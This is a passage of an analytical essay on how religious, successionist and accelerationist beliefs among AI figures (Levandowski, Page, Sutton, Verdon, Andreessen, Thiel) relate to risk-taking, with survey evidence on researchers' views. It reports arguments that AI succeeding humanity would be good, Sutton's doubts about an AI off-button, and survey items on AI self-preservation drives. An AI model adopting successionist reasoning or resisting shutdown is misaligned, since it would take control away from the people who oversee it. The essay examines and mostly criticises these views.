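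In November 2023 Levandowski told Bloomberg that he was reviving Way of the Future. Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Reboots Church of AI* quotes him describing it as a way for people in rural America to help decide how companies should build technology. He claimed a congregation of "a couple thousand people". Valentino looked for them a year later for *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and found a Reddit group with 342 members, including Valentino. It was unclear whether Levandowski had anything to do with the group.

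### Levandowski's record on safety

Levandowski's attitude to risk is better documented than his congregation. He told Charles Duhigg of *The New Yorker* in 2018 that "safety cannot be your No. 1 concern" if your job is to advance technology, because the safest choice is always to leave the car in the driveway. KQED's *Anthony Levandowski* repeats the remark and Duhigg's account of a 2011 crash on a California freeway.

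Levandowski had changed the software of Google's test cars so he could take them on forbidden routes. When an executive named Isaac Taylor objected, the two men went for a drive to settle the argument. Their car failed to make room for another car merging onto the freeway, and the other car spun into the median. Levandowski swerved to avoid it, and Taylor badly injured his spine. According to Duhigg, neither man went back to check on the other driver. Levandowski later sent colleagues a video of the incident and defended it as a valuable source of data. Google told Duhigg that the other driver had failed to yield and that its own car had hit nothing.

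He took similar risks at Pronto, a company he started later. In 2018 he crossed the United States in a car driven by Pronto's system. KQED found from the company's video that the car often broke the speed limit, including on the Golden Gate Bridge, where it drove at 55 miles per hour in a 45 zone. When it joined a freeway behind a slow lorry, it braked to 17 miles per hour. Pronto said the car had been keeping up with traffic on the bridge, but the highway patrol did not accept that as an excuse.

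The trade-secrets case arose from thousands of files that Levandowski downloaded from Google in 2016 as he prepared to leave the company. Uber soon bought his new company. In August 2020 he pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts and admitted that he had taken a confidential progress report to benefit himself and Uber. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* quotes the judge, who called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence. *Uber put $100m into Kalanick's Atoms, which hired Levandowski* (Popa, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that he is leading work on robotaxis at Atoms, which is run by Uber's former head, Travis Kalanick. Atoms denies that it is entering that market.

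The fact that a man who wanted to build a god also took risks with other people's safety cannot show that his belief caused his conduct. The freeway crash came four years before he founded the church, and nobody has shown what he believed about superintelligence at the time. Google kept him in his job after the crash and eventually paid him more than $120 million, which would encourage most people to carry on. He also had an ordinary justification, since driverless cars might save many lives. A taste for bold schemes could explain both the church and the risky driving. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to compare many engineers who had the same pay, rivals and temperament but different beliefs.

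El Cronista's *El inventor de los autos autónomos dice que son una ilusión* reports that he also came to doubt driverless cars and decided that computers were still stupid.

### De Garis, Page and Sutton

Levandowski hoped that humans would keep some rights under the machine. Successionists go further and think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of life. Not all of them want humans to die out, but some say they could accept it.

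Hugo de Garis, a researcher who had tried to build artificial brains, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that a war over whether to build godlike machines would kill billions of people later this century. "Cosmists" would want to build the machines, and "Terrans" would want to stop the Cosmists because the machines might exterminate humanity. De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists, although he thought the Terrans had good reason to be afraid. His Cosmists would risk human extinction, whereas Fedorov, whom later writers called a cosmist, wanted to bring back every human who had ever lived.

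Larry Page, Google's co-founder, reportedly defended a milder version at a birthday party for Elon Musk. Metz and colleagues place the argument in 2015, while Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson puts it in 2013. Page expected people to merge with machines, and thought that different kinds of intelligence would eventually compete and the best would win. When Musk said that this would doom humanity, Page called him a speciesist, meaning someone who unfairly favours their own species. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) quotes Page's reported view that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The wording comes from a summary of Page's position in a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. Musk and his friends are the main sources for the whole story, and Musk later competed with Google.

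Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on reinforcement learning. In talks since 2023 he has argued that succession is inevitable. He reasons that no authority can make all of humanity act together, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will then tend to gain resources and power. He concludes that people should prepare for succession and welcome it. He includes humans enhanced by AI among the possible successors, so he is not predicting that everyone will die.

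Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, an excerpt from a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, reports that Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether parents would want a button that could turn a child off if it did the wrong thing. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton replied that he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". Landymore covers the same essay in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, but that headline doesn't fit Sutton, because he has not hidden his views and accepting an outcome is different from hoping for it.

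### The argument and the replies to it

Successionists argue that lives matter because of the minds that live them. If a being can think, feel and care about others, it should make no moral difference whether it is made of cells or silicon. They also argue that machines could have such minds, and that these could be far more numerous, longer-lived and richer in experience than human ones. They conclude that a future full of machine minds could contain more value than a human future, and that it could therefore be good for machines to replace people.

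Many of their critics accept the first claim, that a thinking, feeling machine would matter as much as a person. Someone can believe this and still object to almost all the claims that follow it.

One objection is that nobody knows whether a machine can feel anything. A machine might write poetry, run an economy and settle other planets without experiencing anything. If so, replacing people would destroy everything of value on Earth and put nothing of value in its place. Greater intelligence might not help, because intelligence and feeling may be separate.

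Another objection is to maximising a single quantity, such as complexity or some formal measure of intelligence. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises successionists who want to do this. A reader replied that successionism does not require it, since replacing every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, an AI model released in 2024, would not maximise anything. But the same reader would not want even a marvellous forest to replace every forest on Earth, because variety has value too. That is a good reason to add new kinds of mind without replacing the existing ones.

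The argument is weakest where it moves from claiming that machine minds would be better than humans to claiming that they should replace humans. Even if machine minds would be wonderful, people could create them without giving up their lives or control of their own affairs. Successionists therefore have to show that humans and machines could not share the future, or that the machines' gains would justify what humans lost. Most people reject that kind of trade in other cases. A hospital may not kill a patient to make room for two happier ones, and a family does not have to leave its home because a more talented family would make better use of it.

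Page's charge of speciesism is meant to answer this. Critics of factory farming use the word for people who ignore an animal's pain only because it is not human, and ignoring a conscious machine's suffering would be a similar fault. But refusing to be replaced is not the same as ignoring someone's suffering. In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined well-meaning aliens who concluded that the world would be better without humans. He thought a person who sided with them would have misunderstood what ethics is for. Successionists can reply that any group could defend its privileges the same way. That objection would be sound if humans wanted to enslave conscious machines, but it does not give the machines a claim to everything.

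Sutton's comparison with children also supports his critics in some ways. Parents restrain a child who is about to hurt someone, and they expect to grow old in safety. And when they decide to have a child, they decide mainly for themselves, whereas the builder of a successor would be deciding for eight billion people who have not agreed to it. *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson* gives the view of Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought, who calls the whole outlook "a program for the planned obsolescence of humanity" and wants governments to regulate AI carefully.

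Saying that succession is inevitable doesn't strengthen the case for it either. Death is inevitable too, but doctors still try to postpone it. Even if machines will eventually take over, it matters a great deal whether they do so in ten years or ten thousand, and what kind of machines they are.

### Waiting for a worthy successor

A promise of immortality can make people less cautious by increasing the possible gain. Successionists may be less cautious because they think human extinction would matter less if machines carried on. Someone who accepts more danger for this reason has unusual values but is not necessarily biased.

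Daniel Faggella, an American AI analyst and podcaster, holds successionist values but argues for caution. He defines a "worthy successor" as a machine so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, instead of humanity, decide the future of life. He thinks such a machine would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers and forms of value. Most machines that companies might build could fail this test, so he wants countries to coordinate and slow the race until they know more about what they are creating.

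This is reasonable on his own terms, because the earlier reasoning about delay also applies to a successor. Suppose an unworthy machine would prevent anyone from building a better one, and ten years of research would raise the chance of a worthy machine from 60 to 70 per cent. If the worthy machine's civilisation would last for thousands of years, waiting would be right no matter how great the successor might be.

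This holds only for people who think a successor could turn out badly. Someone who thinks any superintelligence would be worthy has no reason to wait. Page is close to this view, since he is reportedly confident that free digital minds would almost certainly bring a good outcome. He and Faggella therefore disagree largely about the facts. A successionist who assumed without good evidence that every powerful machine would be worthy could be biased even by successionist standards.

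### How many successionists there are

Nobody seems to have counted the successionists in the frontier labs. Torres calls belief in a digital future "an orthodox religious view within Silicon Valley" and says nearly everyone there shares it, but gives no figures. Torres also classes as successionists people who want humans to upload their minds or merge with machines, arguing that they would become a new species, though many of those people would say they were trying to survive.

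Sam Altman is one of Torres's main examples. In 2017 Altman wrote that humans could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. He presented the merger as a way to avoid being replaced. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to help people, "not entities to replace them". Torres doubts Altman's sincerity, but neither statement shows that Altman wants humanity to end.

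Torres also reports that Yudkowsky once said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create good superintelligences. Yudkowsky is now among the best-known campaigners against building superintelligence. If Torres represents him fairly, a person can value a machine successor that highly and still be one of the most cautious people in the field.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told Price that only a small number of people hold successionist beliefs, but that some of them are in positions of great influence. There are enough of them to hold meetings, such as the 2026 symposium that Sigal Samuel covered in the *Vox* article "The people who actually want AI to replace humanity". Attendance would be a poor measure of support, because such events also attract curious people and critics.

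In a 2026 interview introduced by Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun argued that so few people can build frontier AI that their beliefs matter a great deal. She was troubled that prominent people could not even agree that humans should stay in control, which makes it harder to pass safety policies. She also said that "doomer" had become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, while founders gained attention by promising to replace all human labour. Effective accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, also use "doomer" as an insult. The founders' promises may owe more to marketing than to successionism, and a company can automate every job without wanting humanity to disappear. But whatever the founders believe, a researcher who fears being called a doomer might keep quiet about a danger.

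Page and Sutton have had the clearest connections to the labs. Page ran Google when it bought DeepMind, and Sutton helped lead DeepMind's office in Edmonton from 2017 until Google closed it in 2023. There is no public evidence that either man's views on succession led DeepMind to skip a test or ignore a warning.

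## Effective accelerationism and Peter Thiel's Antichrist lectures

Page and Sutton played down the danger of AI because they valued what might come after humanity. Effective accelerationists and the investor Peter Thiel treat restraint as the danger. The accelerationists think restraint works against a tendency built into physics, while Thiel thinks it could bring to power the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition rules the world shortly before its end.

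### Verdon's argument from thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. One of its founders wrote as "Beff Jezos", and the podcast Bankless introduces him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who started the AI company Extropic. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) sets out the movement's theory.

Verdon and bayeslord start from dissipative adaptation, an idea that the physicist Jeremy England developed to explain how life might arise. Matter driven by an outside source of energy, such as molecules in a sunlit pool, may settle into arrangements that absorb energy well and release it as heat. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy, or disorder. Living things do this by multiplying, and intelligence helps them find more resources, so on this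 view physics favours both. Verdon and bayeslord extend the idea to companies and states, which compete for resources much as organisms do. They call capitalism a form of intelligence because it moves resources to those who use them well.

Verdon and bayeslord argue against regulation using a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher, which they take to mean that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. If half the plants in a field double each year and the other half triple, the faster plants soon take over and the average growth rate rises, whereas it stays the same if all the plants are alike. In their view, regulators suppress this variety and rely on models too crude for a chaotic economy. Verdon and bayeslord ask people to have "faith in the dynamical adaptation process" and follow the "will of the universe". Some members, including Beff, call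 themselves post-humanists and expect intelligence to leave the human body behind on its way to the stars.

The physics supports much less than this. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the science, places at the movement's core the idea that thermodynamics favours ever more complex and intelligent life. But the theorem behind the word "exponentially" compares a process with its exact reverse:

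P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the total entropy produced and k is a constant of nature. The more entropy a process produces, the less likely it is to run backwards, which is why a broken egg never reassembles itself. The formula alone can't show whether one future, such as a world full of data centres, is more likely than another, such as a world full of farms. A forest fire also turns energy into heat very quickly, without any intelligence. And thermodynamics determines the direction of a change but not its speed. At ordinary pressure, for example, diamond tends to become graphite, but too slowly for anyone to notice.

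The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that a statement about what is the case does not by itself imply what anyone ought to do, so even perfect physics would not be enough to settle that. A reader of the notes made the same objection with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil. The supposed will of the universe also covers everything people do, including safety laws and campaigns against AI. These arose from the same physics as start-ups did, so physics gives no reason to favor the start-ups.

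Verdon could repair the argument by adding that more intelligent life is good. Many people would accept some version of that, but the conclusion would then rest on this value judgment, and the physics would only bear on how to achieve it. It would also be unclear whether speed serves that aim. In Fisher's theorem, average fitness rises because the less fit leave fewer descendants. An economy with thousands of competing firms can survive the failure of some of them, but humanity has only one civilisation, and no one would be left to learn from an experiment that destroyed it.

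The notes come closest to bias where they rely on a general principle instead of evidence about a particular danger. Verdon and bayeslord see no need to worry that unconscious machines might displace conscious beings, because they expect unconsciousness to be an evolutionary disadvantage. They offer no evidence for this, and bacteria, which aren't conscious as far as anyone can tell, have thrived for billions of years.

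Effective accelerationists' best argument does not depend on physics. Officials know little about a new technology, while a market can try many uses for it at once. This is a good reason not to dictate how companies use AI, but it does little to justify opposing tests of a system that might kill people who never agreed to the risk.

### Andreessen and the cost of delay

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen expressed a similar outlook more plainly in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the resulting preventable deaths "a form of murder". His examples of what AI might prevent, quoted by TechRadar, include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war.

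Much of this is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. If a regulator takes an extra year to approve a good drug, some patients die waiting. But Andreessen counted only the lives that AI would save, and Fortune (2023) asked about the lives it might end. Suppose N people die because of a one-year pause whom AI would have saved, but the pause lowers by c the chance of a disaster that would kill D people. The pause saves lives on balance when cD is greater than N.

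| Lives AI would save in a year | Deaths in the disaster | Cut in risk that justifies the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8 billion | more than 0.0125 percentage points |
| 62 million (every death in the world) | 8 billion | more than about 0.8 points |
| 1 million | 10 million | more than 10 points |

Andreessen could therefore be right about many kinds of AI, such as a system that reads medical scans. But for a system that might kill everyone, even a small improvement in safety would outweigh the deaths caused by delay. Calling those deaths murder doesn't change the comparison, because by the same reasoning a builder who rushes out a system murders the people it kills.

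The manifesto's creed-like form is much more religious than its reasoning. 404 Media quotes a line that calls AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone". Instead of references, Andreessen listed "patron saints", beginning with Beff Jezos and bayeslord. He also said he believed in a "techno-capital machine" that spirals upward forever, and Fortune (2023) pointed out that he left out hundreds of years of market crashes. Some of this is showmanship, but a creed leaves no room for exceptions, and the claim about "any deceleration" rules out even a pause that would save lives. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, so a wish for profit would explain the manifesto about as well as a hope of salvation.

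### Thiel's argument

Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir and was DeepMind's first major investor. In autumn 2025, he gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. Recordings leaked, and Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) gives the fullest account. He had spoken on the subject in Paris in 2023 and returned there in early 2026, when Fortune (2026) described his message as a choice between a "one-world state" and Armageddon. He gave the lectures again in Rome that March.

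Thiel takes the dangers of technology seriously, and told the Hoover Institution in 2024 that nuclear weapons and AI have apocalyptic potential. In *Voyages to the End of the World*, published in First Things, he and Sam Wolfe write that with the atomic bomb, science "created the means to end the world". They recall the 1946 film *One World or None*, which presented worldwide control of atomic energy as a matter of life and death. Thiel expects fear of AI, climate change and engineered diseases to revive the demand for worldwide control.

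In Thiel's account, the Antichrist will talk constantly about catastrophe and promise "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, where sudden destruction follows it. Thiel thinks frightened people will then accept a world government that can stop dangerous research everywhere and that nobody can escape. He already sees parts of such a system in tax treaties, sanctions and the network banks use for international payments. Reader Supported News' *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession*, a copy of Laura Bullard's article for *WIRED*, reports that Thiel feared the Antichrist's reign far more than a technological disaster.

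According to Gizmodo, Thiel said the modern Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg or Eliezer Yudkowsky. He called these two and Nick Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist". The word "Luddite" fits Yudkowsky and Bostrom badly. Yudkowsky wants to stop superintelligence but has long hoped that technology will end death, and Bostrom has recently defended launching superintelligence fairly early. Thiel has a better case against a 2019 paper in which Bostrom discussed global surveillance and policing as protection against technologies that could destroy civilisation.

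Thiel's argument also partly works without the Bible. A permanent world tyranny would be a catastrophe too, and frightened people give governments more power. WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*, a sympathetic Christian account, summarizes his complaint as being that people fear Armageddon too much and the Antichrist too little. Suppose a restriction lowers the chance of another catastrophe by *a* and raises the chance of permanent tyranny by *b*. Someone who thinks the tyranny would be ten times as bad as the other catastrophe should still support the restriction if *a* is more than ten times *b*.

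The argument then depends on how likely a particular law or treaty is to produce a world state. Countries have restricted nuclear tests and ozone-destroying chemicals by treaty for decades without merging into a single state. Unrestricted AI could also create a tyranny by giving one government or company overwhelming power. The columnist Ross Douthat suggested to Thiel that an Antichrist might use Palantir's surveillance technology.

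The biblical version makes *b* much harder to estimate fairly. If a promise of safety is the mark of the Antichrist, a kind and reasonable regulator looks more suspicious than a brutal one, so evidence that would normally reassure people counts as a warning. Thiel also gives little guidance to anyone deciding whether to launch a dangerous system. He and Wolfe answer "Antichrist or Armageddon?" with "Neither", and look forward to new miracles and new technologies. In the lectures he declined to offer a "systematic formula" and told his audience to think for themselves.

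### Objections from theologians

Christians have wrongly identified the Antichrist many times, which is a good reason to doubt the next identification. Thiel and Wolfe themselves list Nero, Muhammad, several popes, Napoleon, Hitler and Franklin Roosevelt among the suspects.

Thiel also relies on the *katechon*, the restrainer of the Antichrist in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife objects that Paul never says what the restrainer is. Thiel told his audience that the United States was the natural candidate for both roles. If so, his scheme gives no way to tell whether stronger American AI companies would delay the Antichrist or help him.

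Another objection is that Thiel applies René Girard's ideas selectively. Girard, a French thinker who taught at Stanford and to whom Thiel traces his Christianity, thought that people copy one another's desires, become rivals, and restore peace by uniting against a scapegoat. In his view, the Gospels expose this habit by showing that the victim is innocent. Patheos' *Peter Thiel’s Political & Theological Vision* (2026), which quotes the priest and Vatican AI adviser Paolo Benanti, finds that Thiel mainly took up the part about rivalry. First Things' *When Envy Turns Apocalyptic*, a friendlier essay, points out that Girard also feared a false peace built on shared fear, and connects this with global bodies that invoke technological risk. Girard's ideas can support a warning about such bodies, but if he was right, a Christian should be very slow to call three critics soldiers of the Antichrist.

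In July 2026 Thiel and Wolfe published a second essay, "The Pope and the Antichrist". In the extract in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), Thiel argues that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living at the end of time. He suggests that Benedict suspected Hans Küng, a theologian who sought world peace through an ethic shared by all religions, of being the Antichrist. Thiel has some evidence of Benedict's concern, including a 2015 letter about the Antichrist's spreading power, but concedes that Benedict never named anyone. Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) argues that Thiel misunderstands Benedict. The extract gives no evidence that Benedict would have opposed rules for AI.

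### The Vatican's case for restraint

The Catholic Church has drawn the opposite policy from the same scriptures. In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence. They welcomed AI as a product of the intelligence God gave humans, but insisted that people remain responsible for what AI does. They took seriously the fear that AI weapons could threaten humanity's survival, and called it idolatry to put something people made in God's place.

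Pope Leo XIV followed with *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of teaching), in May 2026. The Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) records his speech, in which he said that AI "needs to be disarmed", a phrase he linked to the Church's work against nuclear weapons. He was troubled by weapons that nobody can effectively control and by algorithms that use prejudiced data to deny people healthcare or work. He urged people not to fear AI and admitted that the Church had no technical answers. He also thanked Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah for taking part.

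Leo quoted Paul's instruction to "keep awake", which comes three verses after the words about peace and safety that alarm Thiel. Neither man can derive his policy from the passage alone, since Thiel reads it fearing governments and Leo reads it fearing powerful technology without public control.

Leo's caution is weak evidence about salvation as a motive for building AI, because he expects salvation from God, not technology, and would lose nothing essential if AI arrived ten years late.

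Thiel attacked the encyclical at the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June. National Catholic Reporter reported that he called Leo an inadvertent "Chinese communist agent", because the letter might slow American companies but would hardly influence China's leaders. AI labs make the same argument about competition, and a treaty that both countries could verify would answer it. But Thiel's theology gives him a reason to distrust the treaty as well, so his religious belief could make him less cautious than rivalry alone would.

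### Opponents and decisions

Accelerationists mostly mock their opponents. Studio Dirt lists "decels" and "safetycels" among the labels in use by 2023. Andreessen wrote that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, but he included "tech ethics" and "risk management" among those ideas, and some people do that work for a living. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that Thiel regards the people he calls "legionnaires" as naive helpers who don't know whom they serve. Lichtenberg still thinks the label ends debate, because nobody can discuss the details of a rule with someone who believes it prepares the way for the Antichrist. Andreessen and Thiel can't expel dissenters as Enfantin could, but they have money and access to politicians.

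It is hard to trace any decision to their ideas. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to Andreessen and would have him as a star guest at his next forum on AI. This is evidence that Andreessen had access to Schumer, but it doesn't show that he changed any law. Thiel once funded Yudkowsky, whom he now counts among the legionnaires of the Antichrist. Lichtenberg notes that Thiel had opposed regulation on political and economic grounds for thirty years, and that his Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate him. Thiel's financial interests and older politics would lead him to the same position without any theology.

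Thiel's clearest political success is J. D. Vance, now the US vice president, who once worked for an investment firm Thiel co-founded. Thiel gave $15 million to a group supporting Vance's Senate campaign in 2022. In his memoir, Vance credits Thiel with a major part in the spiritual journey that led him to the Catholic Church. Thiel worried in his 2025 San Francisco lectures that Vance was "too close to the Pope".

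## Surveys and experiments on belief and risk

Thiel and Andreessen have explained their beliefs at length, but most people who build AI have not. Surveys can reach some of these people, and experiments can test whether a belief changes how much risk someone will take. The main surveys of AI researchers covered danger, while surveys of scientists and transhumanists covered religion and long life.

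### What AI researchers worry about

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 of the replies, 77 per cent of them from people in universities or research organisations. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 54 per cent saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33 per cent thought the two were about equal and 9 per cent saw more risks. In a 2023 survey of the British public, 28 per cent saw more risks than benefits.

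UCL's respondents mostly expected modest benefits. Three-quarters chose better access to education, 72 per cent easier jobs and 55 per cent help with household tasks. But they chose from a list written for a survey of the public, so their answers can't show how many also hoped for an end to ageing.

The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. About 3 per cent named a threat to human existence, compared with 11 per cent who named malicious use and 9 per cent who named misinformation. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent figure was about the same in universities and in industry. Another 4 per cent worried about controlling AI or aligning it with human values. Adding everyone who mentioned superintelligence, safety in general or a loss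 of human agency would bring the total to at most 12 per cent.

The other 88 per cent may still have taken the danger seriously. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent may worry more about fake news, which is already a problem. In 2023 the group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers directly for probabilities, and roughly 40 per cent of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this approach treats researchers as if they could foresee the future, and that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Both criticisms are fair, but asking for a single worry hides every concern except the first.

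Four in ten of UCL's respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29 per cent agreed. About half thought AGI was inevitable. They were much more likely than those who doubted it to favour the fastest possible development, but also more likely to name extinction or loss of control as their main worry (5 per cent to 1 per cent). Those who favoured speed were not necessarily the same people as those who named these worries.

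### Tools, agents and forecasts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind this disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and got 111 responses, about two-thirds from academics. Respondents rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and said when they thought people should build AGI.

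The answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, wanted AGI sooner and thought others exaggerated the catastrophic risks. Those in the other expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and were more cautious. Even so, 77 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

If Field is right, disagreement about the facts explains much of the difference in caution. An engineer who thinks of AI as a tool has little reason to delay it, whatever they believe about death. But someone who badly wants the technology may also take comfort in believing it can always be switched off, and Field's data can't show whether that belief makes people want to move fast or helps them justify it.

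Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the research on AI safety. Nearly two-thirds of his respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. People who knew the term better were somewhat less likely to think others overstated catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23). The causation could also run the other way, since people who aren't worried have less reason to read about the danger. Field tried to change opinions by randomly giving respondents one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article. He found no clear effect, but only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so he could have detected only a large one.

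In August 2026, Anthropic compared its staff's expectations of AI with the public's. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91 per cent of the staff who answered, and 39 per cent of US adults, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of US workers. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, and reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median forecast for US growth in 2030 was 17.1 per cent for staff and 5.4 per cent for the public.

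In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each. Sacher and colleagues therefore attribute the gap mainly to different experiences of what AI can do. Among people who used AI at work, 59 per cent of Anthropic staff and 26 per cent of the public said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. Selection probably matters too, because people who expected little from AI would be less likely to take a job at Anthropic.

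Expecting such large advances isn't evidence of a salvational motive. A person can expect a Nobel-level discovery without hoping to live for ever, and anyone who expects 17 per cent growth has a financial reason to work on AI. The same forecasts can also make people more afraid. Researchers studying hope and caution therefore have to account for people's forecasts, or they may attribute to religion an effect that comes from expecting faster progress.

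Optimism doesn't necessarily turn people against regulation either. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares 5,410 US adults, surveyed in August 2024, with about 1,000 AI experts. The experts were far more enthusiastic about AI, but both groups worried that regulation would not go far enough.

### Religion among scientists and transhumanists

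In 2005, the sociologist Elaine Howard Ecklund ran the best-known survey of American scientists' religion. Of 1,646 researchers at 21 leading universities, about a third did not believe in God, and roughly 30 per cent thought there was no way to know whether God exists. The survey covered seven natural and social sciences but not computer science. Her later international survey covered biologists and physicists. Both surveys were about ordinary religion, so neither estimates how many AI developers hope that technology will save them.

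Transhumanists have answered questions much closer to that hope. The World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded in 1998, surveyed its members three times in the following decade. Campa (2026) compiles the results in *Transumanesimo e religioni*.

| Year | Answers | Response rate | Secular | Religious or spiritual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 606 | 26% | 64% | 26% |
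| 2005 | 586 | 36% | 62% | 24% |
| 2007 | 760 | 20% | 64% | 31% |

The remaining members chose "other", "none of the above" or "don't know". The rise in religious members in 2007 may partly reflect changes to the questionnaire. The association had added options such as "pantheist" and "Mormon", and fewer people then said that none of the options fitted. Only 1 per cent chose "transhumanist" as their religious or spiritual outlook. A 2012 survey for the Terasem Movement Foundation, a transhumanist organisation, classed 81 per cent of respondents as not religious.

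The association also asked members what they wanted. Hughes (2007), in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue*, reports that in 2005, 80 per cent thought it would be good if people could live for hundreds of years or longer. Seventy-eight per cent said they would consider uploading their minds to computers if that were the only way to continue as a conscious person. Ninety-three per cent expected progress to come from human effort and not from God. Many of these people wanted technology to give them something that religions promise, and most of them were secular.

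It is harder to tell how cautious the respondents were. Hughes reports that 94 per cent preferred being generally open to new technology over trying to ban it, but a person can oppose a ban and still want years of testing. Because nearly everyone agreed, the question also does little to distinguish careful members from careless ones. Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, was struck that almost a third of the 2007 respondents expected technology to cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". He took this to mean that they were happy to promote technologies they thought would do great harm. They may have meant only that the change would be sudden and huge, which would be closer to millenarianism than to nihilism.

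Religious people can hold transhumanist hopes. The Mormon Transhumanist Association (2011) reported that 77 per cent of its 120 members were theists. But believers in God generally seem less interested in technological immortality. Hughes cites a pilot survey of 430 people by the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge, in which a third of atheists and agnostics supported the idea of uploading minds, compared with 10 to 20 per cent of firm believers in God.

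The respondents were members of an association, about 90 per cent of them men, and they answered nearly twenty years ago. Campa, who took part in the movement, warns against assuming that they represent transhumanists today. They represent the staff of frontier labs even less well. O'Donovan and colleagues questioned AI researchers, as did Field, but neither study reports questions about religion or the hope of escaping death. The evidence still lacks a survey that asks the same AI developers both what they hope for and how much danger they would accept.

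### Reminders of God and risk-taking

Psychologists have tried to test whether religious thoughts make people take risks. They usually use priming, which means exposing people to an idea, often without drawing attention to it, and then measuring what they do. PsyPost (2014) reported on experiments by Kai Qin Chan, Eddie Tong and Yan Lin Tan, who found that exposure to the word "God" could increase risk-taking in some situations, even among people who didn't believe in God.

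Kupor, Laurin and Levav (2015) found in *Anticipating divine protection?* that reminders of God made people more willing to take risks that broke no moral rule, apparently because the risks seemed less dangerous. The effect was stronger in people who saw God as a reliable source of protection. If this were right, it would be a clear case of a religious idea making people underestimate danger.

The finding that religious primes increase risk taking has not held up well. In *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?*, Gervais and colleagues (2020) repeated two of the original studies with 1,104 participants. They preregistered their method and analysis before collecting the data, which stops researchers from trying several analyses and reporting only the one that works. They judged the results in four ways, including by combining the old and new data, and none supported the original finding.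 FORRT's *Anticipating Divine Protection?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists another failed attempt from 2023.

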